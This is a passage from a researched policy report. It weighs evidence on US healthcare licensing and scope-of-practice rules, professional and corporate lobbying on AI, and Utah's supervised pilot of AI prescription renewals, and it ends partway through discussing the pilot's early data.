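In the early twentieth century, midwives attended about 40% of American births, and most states let anyone practise midwifery. Puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract, killed more mothers than anything else, and doctors and health officials blamed midwives for it. Some wanted to abolish midwifery, while others thought that impractical and proposed licensing midwives and teaching them to keep clean and recognise complications.

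Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used death records from before and after the change, which were available for 18 of those states. It found that licensing cut maternal deaths by 7–8% (plausible range roughly 3% to 12%). The average death rate was about 650 per 100,000 births, so licensing prevented more than 40 deaths per 100,000. If the whole effect fell on births attended by midwives, deaths among those mothers dropped by about 18%.

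The checks support the result. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in the states that were about to pass a law. If general hygiene had improved at the same time as the laws, deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. Anderson and colleagues also found no sign that licensing had encouraged people to record maternal deaths under other causes, such as kidney disease.

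Doctors were right that untrained midwives were dangerous, but wrong to suggest that mothers were safer with a doctor than with any midwife. Several studies at the time found that more mothers died under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. Doctors came to births after seeing patients with infectious diseases, and they overused forceps, which could tear the mother and let infection in.

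The laws that worked were also much milder than abolition. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and even these laws reduced deaths by about 5%. Deaths may have fallen more where midwives had to graduate from a midwifery school, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this. The number of professional midwives did not fall, although nobody counted the neighbours and grandmothers who helped at births informally. Better training probably explains much of the benefit.

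Later rule changes in occupations that were already regulated have usually had little measurable effect on health. Anderson and colleagues report that Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) found no better teeth among Air Force recruits from states with the strictest licensing of dentists than among other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in those states. Markowitz and colleagues (2017) found that requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor did not change birth weights or injuries to babies, but made caesareans more likely.

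In some modern states, licensing allows new practitioners into a profession. Kiser (2024) studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states began licensing midwives who are not nurses. She found little evidence that this changed the health of mothers or babies. Low-risk pregnancies accounted for much of the increase, so the result is weak evidence about difficult births.

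### Nurse practitioners in ordinary clinics

Nurse practitioners are nurses with a graduate degree who can diagnose illness and, in most places, prescribe drugs. They train for about half as long as doctors and earn about half as much. American states have gradually let them do more without a doctor.

*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared insurance claims under different state rules for nurse practitioners and found that stricter rules raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up for a healthy child, by 3–16%. When nurse practitioners gained independence, their wages rose and doctors' wages fell, so doctors had a financial stake in the rules.

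Kleiner and colleagues found no evidence that the rules affected quality or safety. But their safety measures included infant mortality and malpractice premiums. Very few infant deaths depend on who carried out a check-up, so care would have to be much worse to show up in such figures. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* used a national survey instead, and found that parents rated their children's health higher after states let nurse practitioners work independently. Parents' ratings can pick up smaller changes than death rates, though a parent may not notice a missed diagnosis.

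Doctors have also warned that independent nurses will drift into work beyond their training. *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (McMichael, 2025) found little evidence that nurse practitioners or physician assistants started providing specialist services after states relaxed their rules, except perhaps nurse practitioners in rural areas. As McMichael concludes, this undermines safety arguments based on such a shift. But about two-thirds of nurse practitioners already work outside primary care, and the finding doesn't show how well they do there.

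Complaints and lawsuits can mislead as measures of bad care because they also depend on who is held responsible. *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael, 2017) found that looser rules for nurse practitioners reduced the number of malpractice payments made for doctors by as much as 31%. That doesn't mean care improved by a third, because patients can sue a supervising doctor for a nurse's mistake, and looser rules remove the supervisor. More of the blame then falls on the nurse, which could explain why *Accept No Substitute* (Isaacs and Jellinek, 2012), a report for the Physicians Foundation, a doctors' organisation, found somewhat more adverse actions recorded against nurse practitioners in the least restrictive states.

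In a report meant to help doctors resist these changes, Isaacs and Jellinek admitted a "lack of hard evidence" that doctors gave better care than their rivals. They recommended funding research to find out. Meanwhile, medical societies kept their campaigns focused "solely and relentlessly on patient safety".

### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

Better evidence came from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans. In December 2016, it began allowing nurse practitioners to work without a doctor's supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of its emergency departments over the next three years.

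Nurse practitioners' raw figures are much better than doctors', but their patients were younger and had fewer chronic illnesses. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 120 minutes on average and cost $813, against 175 minutes and $978 for doctors' patients. Within 30 days, 0.8% had a preventable hospitalisation (one that good earlier care can usually avoid), against 1.4% of doctors' patients.

Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff rota. Managers set shifts months ahead, so patients who arrive on a Tuesday with two nurse practitioners on duty are no sicker on average than those on a Tuesday with one, but they are more likely to see a nurse practitioner. For example, if the extra nurse practitioner takes over 20 of every 100 patients from doctors, the average stay for all 100 rises by 3.6 minutes, and nothing else about the day differs, then those 20 patients account for the entire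 increase and stayed 18 minutes longer on average.

Seeing a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 18 minutes, or 11%, and raised its cost by 7%. It also raised preventable hospitalisations by 20%, or one extra admission for every 400 patients. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show whether they rose or fell, since it is compatible with anything from one extra death per 900 patients to one fewer per 300.

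The gap was larger for harder cases. Nurse practitioners raised costs by 12% for the quarter of patients with the most chronic illnesses, and by 25% for those with the most dangerous conditions, such as heart attacks and kidney failure. They ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often, which costs money but is also what a careful clinician with less training should do. Chan and Chen estimate that giving nurse practitioners a quarter of all emergency patients would cost the system $129 million a year after counting their lower pay. Giving them the simplest quarter would cost about a fifth as much.

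The two groups' performance also overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. The difference between a good doctor and a mediocre one was larger than the average difference between the professions.

Both sides reacted predictably. The American Medical Association publicised the main findings in *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. Jennifer Schmitz, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, expressed concerns about the method and said the result minimised the role of advanced nurses, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. *Scope-of-Practice Laws*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours loosening these rules, claims that they "do not make us safer", which is too sweeping, at least for emergency care.

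Chan and Chen's results don't really contradict those of Kleiner and colleagues. A healthy child's check-up leaves less room for a serious mistake than an emergency visit by a veteran with several chronic illnesses. Preventable admissions are also much more sensitive to the quality of a visit than infant deaths are. Chan and Chen cite Currie and Zhang (2025), whose work suggests that non-doctors in the same veterans' system may do no worse than doctors in primary care, though most of that evidence comes from when doctors still supervised them.

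The researchers also asked different questions. Chan and Chen measured what happens when someone already in an emergency department sees a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor. A change in state law can also let people see a nurse practitioner when they would otherwise have seen nobody. If care is slightly worse per visit but many more people receive it, health across the state could still improve. Alexander and Schnell (2019) found evidence that access to mental health care and mental health outcomes improved after states loosened their rules on nurse practitioners.

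### Nurse anaesthetists

American nurses have given anaesthetics for about 150 years, and many rural hospitals have no anaesthetist (a specialist doctor) available. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, used to pay for a nurse's anaesthetic only if an anaesthetist or the surgeon supervised it. From November 2001 state governors could opt their states out of this rule, and fourteen had done so by 2005.

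Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, used Medicare bills for 481,440 hospital stays between 1999 and 2005 to study deaths in hospital and seven kinds of complication, such as a collapsed lung. Neither rose significantly in the states that opted out of the supervision rule, and the researchers recommended dropping the rule nationwide. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for the research.

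The title overstates what the study shows, because opting out hardly changed who gave the anaesthetics. In the opt-out states, the share of operations in which nurses worked without an anaesthetist rose from 17.6% to 22.5%. In the other states it rose from 7% to 12%, almost the same increase. Dulisse and Cromwell acknowledged this, and counted it as another reason to think the policy was harmless. The study shows that the opt-out did no visible harm in those years, but it provides little evidence about how safe unsupervised nurses are.

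The sample also included only about 27,000 hospital stays in states that had already opted out, and nurses worked without an anaesthetist in roughly 6,000 of those. Around 2% of such patients died in hospital from any cause. Deaths caused by the anaesthetic are far rarer, so even a large proportional increase in them could have gone unnoticed.

Anaesthetists had other objections to the 2010 study. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Summary of Research Studies Comparing Anesthesia Professionals* (2015), which prints studies that favour doctors in green and those that favour nurses in red, points out who paid for the study. It also criticises the study for not adjusting enough for how sick patients were and for using an unreliable billing code to identify nurses working alone. If anaesthetists helped in some of the cases billed that way, the two groups would look more alike than they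 are.

The complaint that the study did not fully account for how sick patients were is fair. Dulisse and Cromwell adjusted for the difficulty of each procedure and thought that further measures would not change their results, but their data lacked the standard score for a patient's physical condition. Even before the rule changed, patients of nurses in the opt-out states were less likely to die, which suggests that these hospitals or their patients differed in ways the adjustments missed.

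The AANA (the nurses' association) responds to such doubts in a fact sheet on the quality of care, which repeats the 2010 findings and adds a 2016 study by Negrusa and colleagues that also found no measurable effect on complications. The anaesthetists' society prefers a study by Silber and colleagues (2000) of 194,430 Medicare patients in Pennsylvania, which found 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 when no anaesthetist directed the case. That study has a similar weakness, because hospitals without anaesthetists may also lack other things that keep patients alive, such as specialist surgeons.

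It is still unclear whether anaesthetists' warnings were right. In 2014 reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, considered more than 8,000 papers and found only six good enough to include, none of which was a randomised trial. They concluded that nobody could say definitively whether one kind of anaesthesia care was better than another. According to the anaesthetists' society, the nurses' association described this review as finding no differences in care, which is a different claim.

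### A starting estimate

There are too few of these studies to estimate what percentage of professional warnings come true, and they cover only rule changes that left good records. They all concern American health care, so they are weaker evidence about lawyers or teachers. Still, they show that such warnings are neither always right nor always wrong. Someone who knows only that a profession has warned about a cheaper rival could reasonably start by putting the odds that the hazard is real and measurable near even, and the odds that the profession's preferred restriction is the best remedy somewhat lower.

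That estimate should be higher when the rival has no training or oversight, as with midwives in 1900, and when the work is difficult, and lower when the rival is licensed and the task is routine. The harms also tended to be moderate. One extra admission per 400 patients is a good reason to send the hardest cases to doctors, but not to bar nurse practitioners from emergency departments.

This is only a rough guide for AI. Like the unlicensed midwife, a general-purpose chatbot usually needs nobody's approval before answering a medical question. But its gaps are harder to guess than those of a nurse practitioner, who has a shorter version of a doctor's training. An AI system may be better than most doctors at recognising a rare disease, yet fail to notice that the person asking is drunk. A nurse who misunderstands a drug also endangers only their own patients, while a chatbot can repeat the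 same error to everyone who asks until the company corrects it for all of them at once.

Chatbots also differ from nurse practitioners in price. Nurse practitioners earn half as much as doctors, but a chatbot costs almost nothing to consult, so many of its users would otherwise have had no advice. For these users, the chatbot should be compared with no service rather than with a doctor.

AI is also harder to study in this way. Anderson and colleagues had forty years of records on an occupation that changed slowly, whereas an AI company may replace its model several times before researchers finish collecting data on the first one. They could also compare states that had changed their laws with states that had not, because the changes came in different years, but chatbots became available in every state at almost the same time.

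## What do lobbying records show?

Professional associations that warn the public about AI also pay lobbyists to influence laws about it. In late 2025 and early 2026, American doctors' and nurses' organisations raised AI with Congress alongside much older concerns about pay, staffing and rival occupations. Federal records seldom show what an organisation asked for or how much of its lobbying spending went on AI, but they do show that companies and their trade groups account for most AI lobbying in Washington.

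### What American law requires

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation with its own lobbyists must report every three months if its lobbying expenses pass a fairly low threshold. It gives the total, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and chooses from a list of broad subjects such as taxes or health. Under each subject it names the bills and other matters it lobbied on, the lobbyists involved, and the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client.

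An organisation that reports its lobbying doesn't have to say whether it supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each issue. If an association spent $1 million and listed fifty issues, one of them AI, it might have spent $900,000 on AI or only enough to pay for a single phone call about it.

The totals are also hard to compare because organisations can choose between three accounting methods. One uses the Act's definition of lobbying, and the other two use definitions from tax law, which can include lobbying state governments and appeals to the public. The Act counts someone as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying, so a surgeon who warns one senator about chatbots once would not appear in the records.

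### The doctors' report, line by line

The American Medical Association's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter covers ten broad subjects and contains more than 200 entries. Nearly half come under Medicare and Medicaid, the government insurance programmes for older and poorer people, and many of those concern how much Medicare pays doctors.

Nine entries name AI or chatbots. Under health issues, the AMA listed payment for AI services, the use of AI in prior authorisation, deepfakes, and "Mental health chatbots/regulatory guardrails". It also listed a draft federal AI bill and the AI provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. That Act had become law the previous July, so the entry may be left over from an earlier report. Under Medicare and Medicaid, the AMA listed payment for AI services again, doctors' use of AI, and chatbots in connection with preventive screening.

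These entries involve different interests. Prior authorisation means an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Doctors object to insurers using AI to refuse requests, and their patients often want the treatment approved too, though doctors also get paid if the insurer approves it. On mental health chatbots, the AMA is closer to an incumbent facing a rival.

The lobbying report lists "AI services/payment" without stating the AMA's position. The AMA might want Medicare to pay doctors who use AI, or to stop paying for AI that works without a doctor. The report also lists the Health Tech Investment Act, which would create a way for Medicare to pay for AI-enabled medical devices, again without a position. Readers can often guess which side the AMA took, but they have to look outside the report, at the AMA's published policies on AI.

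The same report lists bills on several occupations that compete with doctors. One, the Improving Care and Access to Nurses Act, would let nurse practitioners and similar nurses do more under Medicare without a doctor. Others would have Medicare pay for more services from pharmacists, chiropractors and audiologists. The AMA was still lobbying on chiropractors 63 years after it created its Committee on Quackery, but now openly and through Congress.

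The AMA's list of agencies doesn't show which of them its lobbyists contacted about chatbots, because the form only required the AMA to name agencies for health issues as a whole. On those issues, 19 AMA lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House, the health department, the agency that runs Medicare, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The highway agency was presumably listed because the AMA had also lobbied on fuel economy standards.

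According to Legis1, a service that compiles lobbying filings, the AMA spent $24.1 million on lobbying in 2025, making it the seventh-biggest spender in the country. Its spending varies by quarter and, by Legis1's count, rose from $6.59 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $8 million in the first quarter of 2025.

The AMA, the American Hospital Association, and AHIP, which represents health insurers, spent a combined $19.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Premium ACA Credits Top Health Lobbying Disclosures* (2026). The AMA accounted for about 34% of the three groups' spending in 2025. If its share stayed the same, it spent roughly $6.6 million in that quarter. Dividing that equally among all its entries gives about $260,000 for AI, but the division is arbitrary, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

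Anyone adding up the filings can also count the same money twice. The entries in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the AMA match those in another filing signed seven minutes later that afternoon. Senate records also show an outside firm lobbying for the AMA on Medicare and Medicaid. Legis1 warns that spending can be counted more than once when an organisation reports its own spending and also hires firms, which is one reason published totals for the same year differ.

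### Nurses who state their position

National Nurses United, a union of registered nurses, spent far less than the AMA but disclosed more. National Nurses United (2026) reported $130,000 for all its federal lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025. The AMA's quarterly average that year was about 46 times that amount.

The union wrote "support", "oppose" or "urge edits" beside most of its entries, although the law did not require it to state a position. The table compares its entries with the AMA's for the following quarter.

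| Bill | AMA | National Nurses United |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act | "all provisions" | Support |
| Lower Health Care Premiums for All Americans Act | "all provisions" | Oppose |
| Lower Health Care Costs Act | Provisions on insurance subsidies | Support |
| SANDBOX Act | Not listed | Oppose |

The first of these bills would stop a Medicare trial in which companies use AI and other technology to help decide prior authorisation requests. Both organisations lobbied on it, but only the nurses' organisation stated in its entry what it wanted.

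The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The nurses also endorsed the Right to Override Act, which would protect clinicians who overrule an AI system's recommendation. They wanted changes to the AI Civil Rights Act and to two bills on employers' use of software to manage or monitor staff, the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act.

A right to overrule a faulty system could protect patients, and it would also preserve nurses' authority at work. The union's other entries show the same mixture of patient and professional interests. It supported minimum staffing levels in hospitals and opposed a proposal to stop classing nursing as a professional degree for student loans. One would expect this from an organisation of employees, who worry mainly about what the hospital will do with AI rather than whether patients will use a chatbot and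 stay at home.

In its filing, the nurses' union listed its AI bills under the code "Intelligence", which is meant for spying, presumably because AI has no code of its own. It repeated its opposition to the SANDBOX Act under at least six other headings, including veterans and medical research. Counting entries would therefore exaggerate the union's focus on AI, since the same $130,000 also paid for lobbying on national health insurance, executive pay and the war in Gaza.

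### Lawyers and teachers

The American Bar Association, the largest association of American lawyers, spends much less on federal lobbying than the AMA. The two national teachers' unions, the National Education Association and the American Federation of Teachers, also spend much less. None of the three is on Legis1's list of the 50 biggest spenders for 2025, where the lowest-ranked organisation spent $10.8 million.

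Lawyers and teachers may care about AI as much as doctors do, but they have less to gain in Washington because states decide who may practise law, and states and local districts run most schools. Doctors depend on Congress for their Medicare fees. A lawyers' group worried about chatbots has more reason to lobby in Albany, where New York legislators have considered S7263, a bill on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. A search of federal records alone would miss lobbying there.

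### How much AI lobbying comes from companies

The professions are a small part of AI lobbying in Washington. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

A lobbyist with five AI clients counts only once in that figure, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings. Corporations or corporate trade groups were the clients in 5,016 of them, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate organizations were the clients in the rest.

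The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). The 30 largest clients include the American Hospital Association, the drug companies' trade group and the device maker Medtronic, but no association of doctors, nurses, lawyers or teachers.

Tanglis and O'Grady found these lobbyists by searching House of Representatives disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and related terms. About 90% of the lobbyists for 2025 matched because a disclosure mentioned AI itself. The researchers point out that the search misses anyone who described the same work in other words, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres. It also counts lobbyists equally whether they spent an hour or the whole year on AI.

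The 82% doesn't measure how much lobbying favours AI companies, because the corporate clients' interests may differ. They include Netflix, News Corp and Google, and a newspaper publisher may well want limits on how AI companies use its articles. Hospitals want to use AI but could also want protection from liability when it fails. The other 18% includes universities and campaign groups, so it doesn't measure lobbying by the professions either.

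Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation of AI and large companies, and its report ends by urging Congress to "reject blanket preemption and deregulatory sandboxes". It also claims that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. The lobbyist counts can't establish that, because Congress might have failed to agree on AI anyway. But the counts come from public filings, and others can repeat the method.

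Spending figures give a different impression. Fortune (2026) reports that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter, by a count from the reform group Issue One. Meta alone spent nearly $7.1 million by Issue One's count, probably close to what the AMA spent. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records.

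The AMA probably spent more than twice as much on lobbying as Anthropic and OpenAI together. But only nine of the AMA's 200-odd entries named AI or chatbots, while AI is the two companies' whole business, so the totals don't show that doctors outspent them on AI. Meta's total isn't a measure of AI lobbying either, because Meta also lobbies about children's safety, privacy and competition law.

### Whether the money works

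Lobbying records can't show whether spending changes the law, but the older dispute over nurse practitioners offers some evidence. *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (McMichael, 2017) compares political spending by healthcare groups with state laws on how independently nurse practitioners and physician assistants could work.

He found that when doctors' groups spent more, states were more likely to keep their restrictions on nurse practitioners. More spending by hospitals' groups was associated with looser rules. Both results fit the groups' financial interests, since doctors compete with nurse practitioners, while hospitals employ them for much less than they pay doctors. A hospital association that calls for wider access to care therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a medical society that calls for safety.

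It is hard to be sure that the money caused the laws. Suppose doctors spend heavily only when a bill to loosen restrictions on nurse practitioners is about to pass, and their campaign cuts its chance of passing from 80% to 50%. In other years they spend little and the law never changes. A simple comparison would then show restrictions loosening only in years of high spending, and would wrongly suggest that the doctors' money had helped to loosen them.

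Comparing states can also overstate the effect of donations. In a state where people respect doctors more, the medical society may have more money, and legislators may be more sympathetic and would have kept the restrictions without donations. Even following the same states over time would not rule out a change in political mood that affects both donations and laws.

Even proof that lobbying changes laws would not show whether those laws make people safer. A lobbyist who gets a meeting because of political spending may still make a true argument, such as that sending the hardest emergency cases to nurse practitioners is dangerous. McMichael's results suggest that interest groups influence licensing laws, and they give us a reason to expect the same with AI, but they don't show which laws were mistakes.

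### What state records add

Some state records show which side an organisation took, which is the largest gap in the federal records. In California, legislative staff write an analysis of a bill at each main stage. Each analysis names the bill's sponsor (the organisation that proposed or promoted it) and lists the groups that registered support or opposition. The 1999 Texas analysis of legal software was useful for a similar reason.

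California law already barred unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a healthcare licence. AB 489, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, extended those rules to companies that develop or deploy AI and gave the licensing boards power to enforce them. A company may not advertise or design a chatbot in a way that implies a licensed person is providing the care.

The bill's sponsors were the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and SEIU California, a union whose members include many healthcare workers. Both have an interest in keeping patients from substituting chatbots for their members. But the law is fairly mild. A chatbot can still explain a blood test or suggest what is causing a cough, as long as its maker doesn't pass it off as a doctor or nurse. This is closer to the label Texas required on legal software than to the earlier ban.

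AB 489 also addresses a harm that would matter however good the AI was. Someone who thinks a nurse is reading their messages may reasonably assume that the nurse will call for help in an emergency. The main reason for caution is that a licensing board run by practitioners could enforce a rule about false titles too broadly, applying it to any chatbot that sounds knowledgeable.

The lists of supporters and opponents are also limited because they include only organisations that registered a view. A technology company might stay silent because it had no objection, or because opposing a ban on fake doctors would look bad.

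California's financial records have some of the same weaknesses as the federal ones. Lobbying firms took in more than $83.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, by Capitol Weekly's count. That figure comes from a form that only outside firms file, so it leaves out organisations' own staff, and Capitol Weekly warns that badly formatted entries in the state database can distort the totals. The forms list the bills a client lobbied on but don't divide the money between them, so it's impossible to tell how much either side spent on AB 489.

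On the other side, the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has drafted a model bill that legislators in any state can introduce as their own. The bill would give AI systems a legal route to provide medical services without a doctor in charge of each case, which goes further than Utah's supervised pilot of AI prescription renewals.

The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, who founded the Cicero Institute, also co-founded the software company Palantir and runs 8VC, an investment firm with holdings in health technology. Companies like those he invests in could profit from such a law, though the law might still be a good idea. If AI care is cheap and reasonably safe, the people who gain most could be those who would otherwise go without care.

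Model bills are also easy to miss in lobbying records. A think tank can publish one without lobbying anyone, and a legislator who copies it doesn't usually have to say where it came from. In 2019, reporters at *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare bills with known model texts, and found more than 10,000 copied almost entirely from them over eight years. More than 2,100 of those had become law. Non-profits in the United States can generally keep their donors' names private, so even a reader who recognises the text may not learn who paid for it.

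### What the records can prove about motive

A lobbying report can prove that an organisation paid people to influence a particular bill in a particular quarter, which is enough to disprove a denial. If National Nurses United told a journalist that it had no view on the SANDBOX Act, for example, its own filing would contradict that claim. The reports also show how long an organisation has lobbied on a subject, and sometimes whether it changed sides.

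The AMA's lobbying list does not by itself show that commercial interest drives its warnings about AI. Chatbots appear in the same document as nurses, pharmacists and chiropractors, but so do stillbirth research, organ donors, gun violence research and youth sports facilities, where doctors have little obvious money at stake. With 200 entries to choose from, someone could pick five that make the AMA look selfish or five that make it look generous.

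The American Medical Association (AMA) presents its lobbying as good for the public. In the introduction to its *AMA Advocacy Impact Report* (2026), it told members that when doctors campaign for a better health system, "everyone benefits". The introduction also puts access to care beside reform of Medicare payments. Doctors may sincerely believe that higher fees keep clinics open, and sometimes they will be right, so neither the AMA's claim nor its lobbying records settle what motivates it.

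Documents that an organisation did not write for the public are usually better evidence of its motives. Even with such documents from the chiropractors' lawsuit, the judge had some doubts about the AMA's motive, so a quarterly lobbying form could not support a firmer conclusion.

The exact wording an organisation asks for reveals more than the fact that it lobbied. For example, the AMA could ask Congress to make mental health chatbot companies direct suicidal users to a crisis line, which would protect patients without creating much work for doctors. It could instead ask Congress to require a licensed clinician to check every conversation. That might also protect patients, but it would make the chatbots far more expensive and guarantee clinicians paid work. The AMA could truthfully describe either request as "Mental health chatbots/regulatory guardrails".

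## Are clinicians' warnings about AI supported by the evidence?

The evidence supports some of clinicians' warnings about AI. There is good evidence that chatbots can fail people in a mental health crisis, and some evidence that software helps insurers refuse care that patients need. Early data from Utah weaken doctors' claim that AI can't judge a routine prescription renewal, but nobody has yet measured how safely it does this without a doctor checking. Nurses mainly fear that hospitals will use AI to put fewer of them on each ward, and there are hardly any figures on that.

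Utah is the best place to start because its medical board objected in writing to an AI system while the state was collecting data on it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

When a patient with high blood pressure runs out of authorised refills, somebody has to approve more. Often the pharmacist contacts the prescriber's office, and the patient may miss doses while waiting for an answer. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system decides whether to approve the refills. The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers free health advice from a chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a programme that let AI legally take part in such medical decisions.

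This would be unauthorised practice without special permission. Utah gave permission through its regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a government waives some rules for a firm and collects data on the results. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to a year.

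A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about their condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

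The service can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The contract lists about 190 permitted drugs. Some, such as vitamin D, carry little risk of a serious mistake. Others need more care, such as flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. The list also included the painkiller ketorolac, an odd choice for monthly renewals because its American label limits the tablets to five days' use.

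Doctors' involvement shrinks over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors review a sample of 5–10% each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor in any phase, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

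Injured patients keep their right to sue Doctronic. But the state promised not to discipline clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, so the named prescriber may never have looked at the case. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

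### The medical board's letter

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, eight doctors and three physician assistants. They complained that they had heard about the pilot only after it began. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect said "no, you don't have a say in it" (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

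On clinical grounds, the board argued that every refill calls for a fresh judgment, in which someone checks the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and makes sure the medicine still works. Otherwise, the board wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Researchers could test these claims by following patients.

The board also wrote that overseeing refills is "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" for safety reasons. That correctly described the law, which is why Doctronic needed a waiver, but it doesn't help decide whether the law should change, which is what the pilot is for. The board referred to "physician authorization", although three of the signatories were physician assistants, who also prescribe. According to Doctronic's application, Utah had already extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, psychologists and pharmacists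 as well.

The clinical claim also overstated what happens in ordinary practice. Doctors often authorise a year of refills at one visit, and the patient then collects several packets of tablets with no new assessment. Doctronic's application cites a 2024 article in which the AMA told doctors that annual prescriptions could save them two hours a day. The AI should therefore be compared with the renewals patients actually get, which sometimes involve only a glance at a message between appointments. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made this comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) when it considered whether the AI should have access to a patient's full health record.

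Hasty renewals by doctors don't make the AI safe, though. A doctor who approves a renewal in ten seconds may have treated that patient for years and remember a kidney problem that the patient wouldn't think to mention to a chatbot.

Doctors' financial interest is also less direct than it looks. Mello (2026) points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that clinicians often do renewals by email without being paid. Many would probably be glad to lose this work, so they have more reason to worry about the precedent than about the renewals themselves. Adam Oskowitz, the doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he imagines AI also ordering tests and analysing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. If the number of patients stayed the same, that would mean far fewer doctors.

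The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still checking every renewal, which was a good answer to the immediate danger but not to the board's worry about later phases. They said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and had changed it. The state, too, was partly arguing about who gets to decide, since officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested in a footnote that the board had sidestepped the law on open meetings.

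The board had accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. Officials denied having any stake in the outcome. They may have had no financial stake, but they had announced a "groundbreaking partnership" in January and would be embarrassed if it failed.

### What the first data show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors checked everything. The table shows its percentages as numbers per 100 requests.

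| The AI's decision | The reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually found them acceptable. Both doctors objected to 3% of the renewals the AI recommended, or about two in every 100 requests. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reported that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the risks in the disputed cases were generally mild. After about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

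These results count against any claim that AI can't handle routine renewals at all. The system seems to err towards caution, and it identified many of the cases that needed a person. But the figures have three serious weaknesses as evidence of safety.

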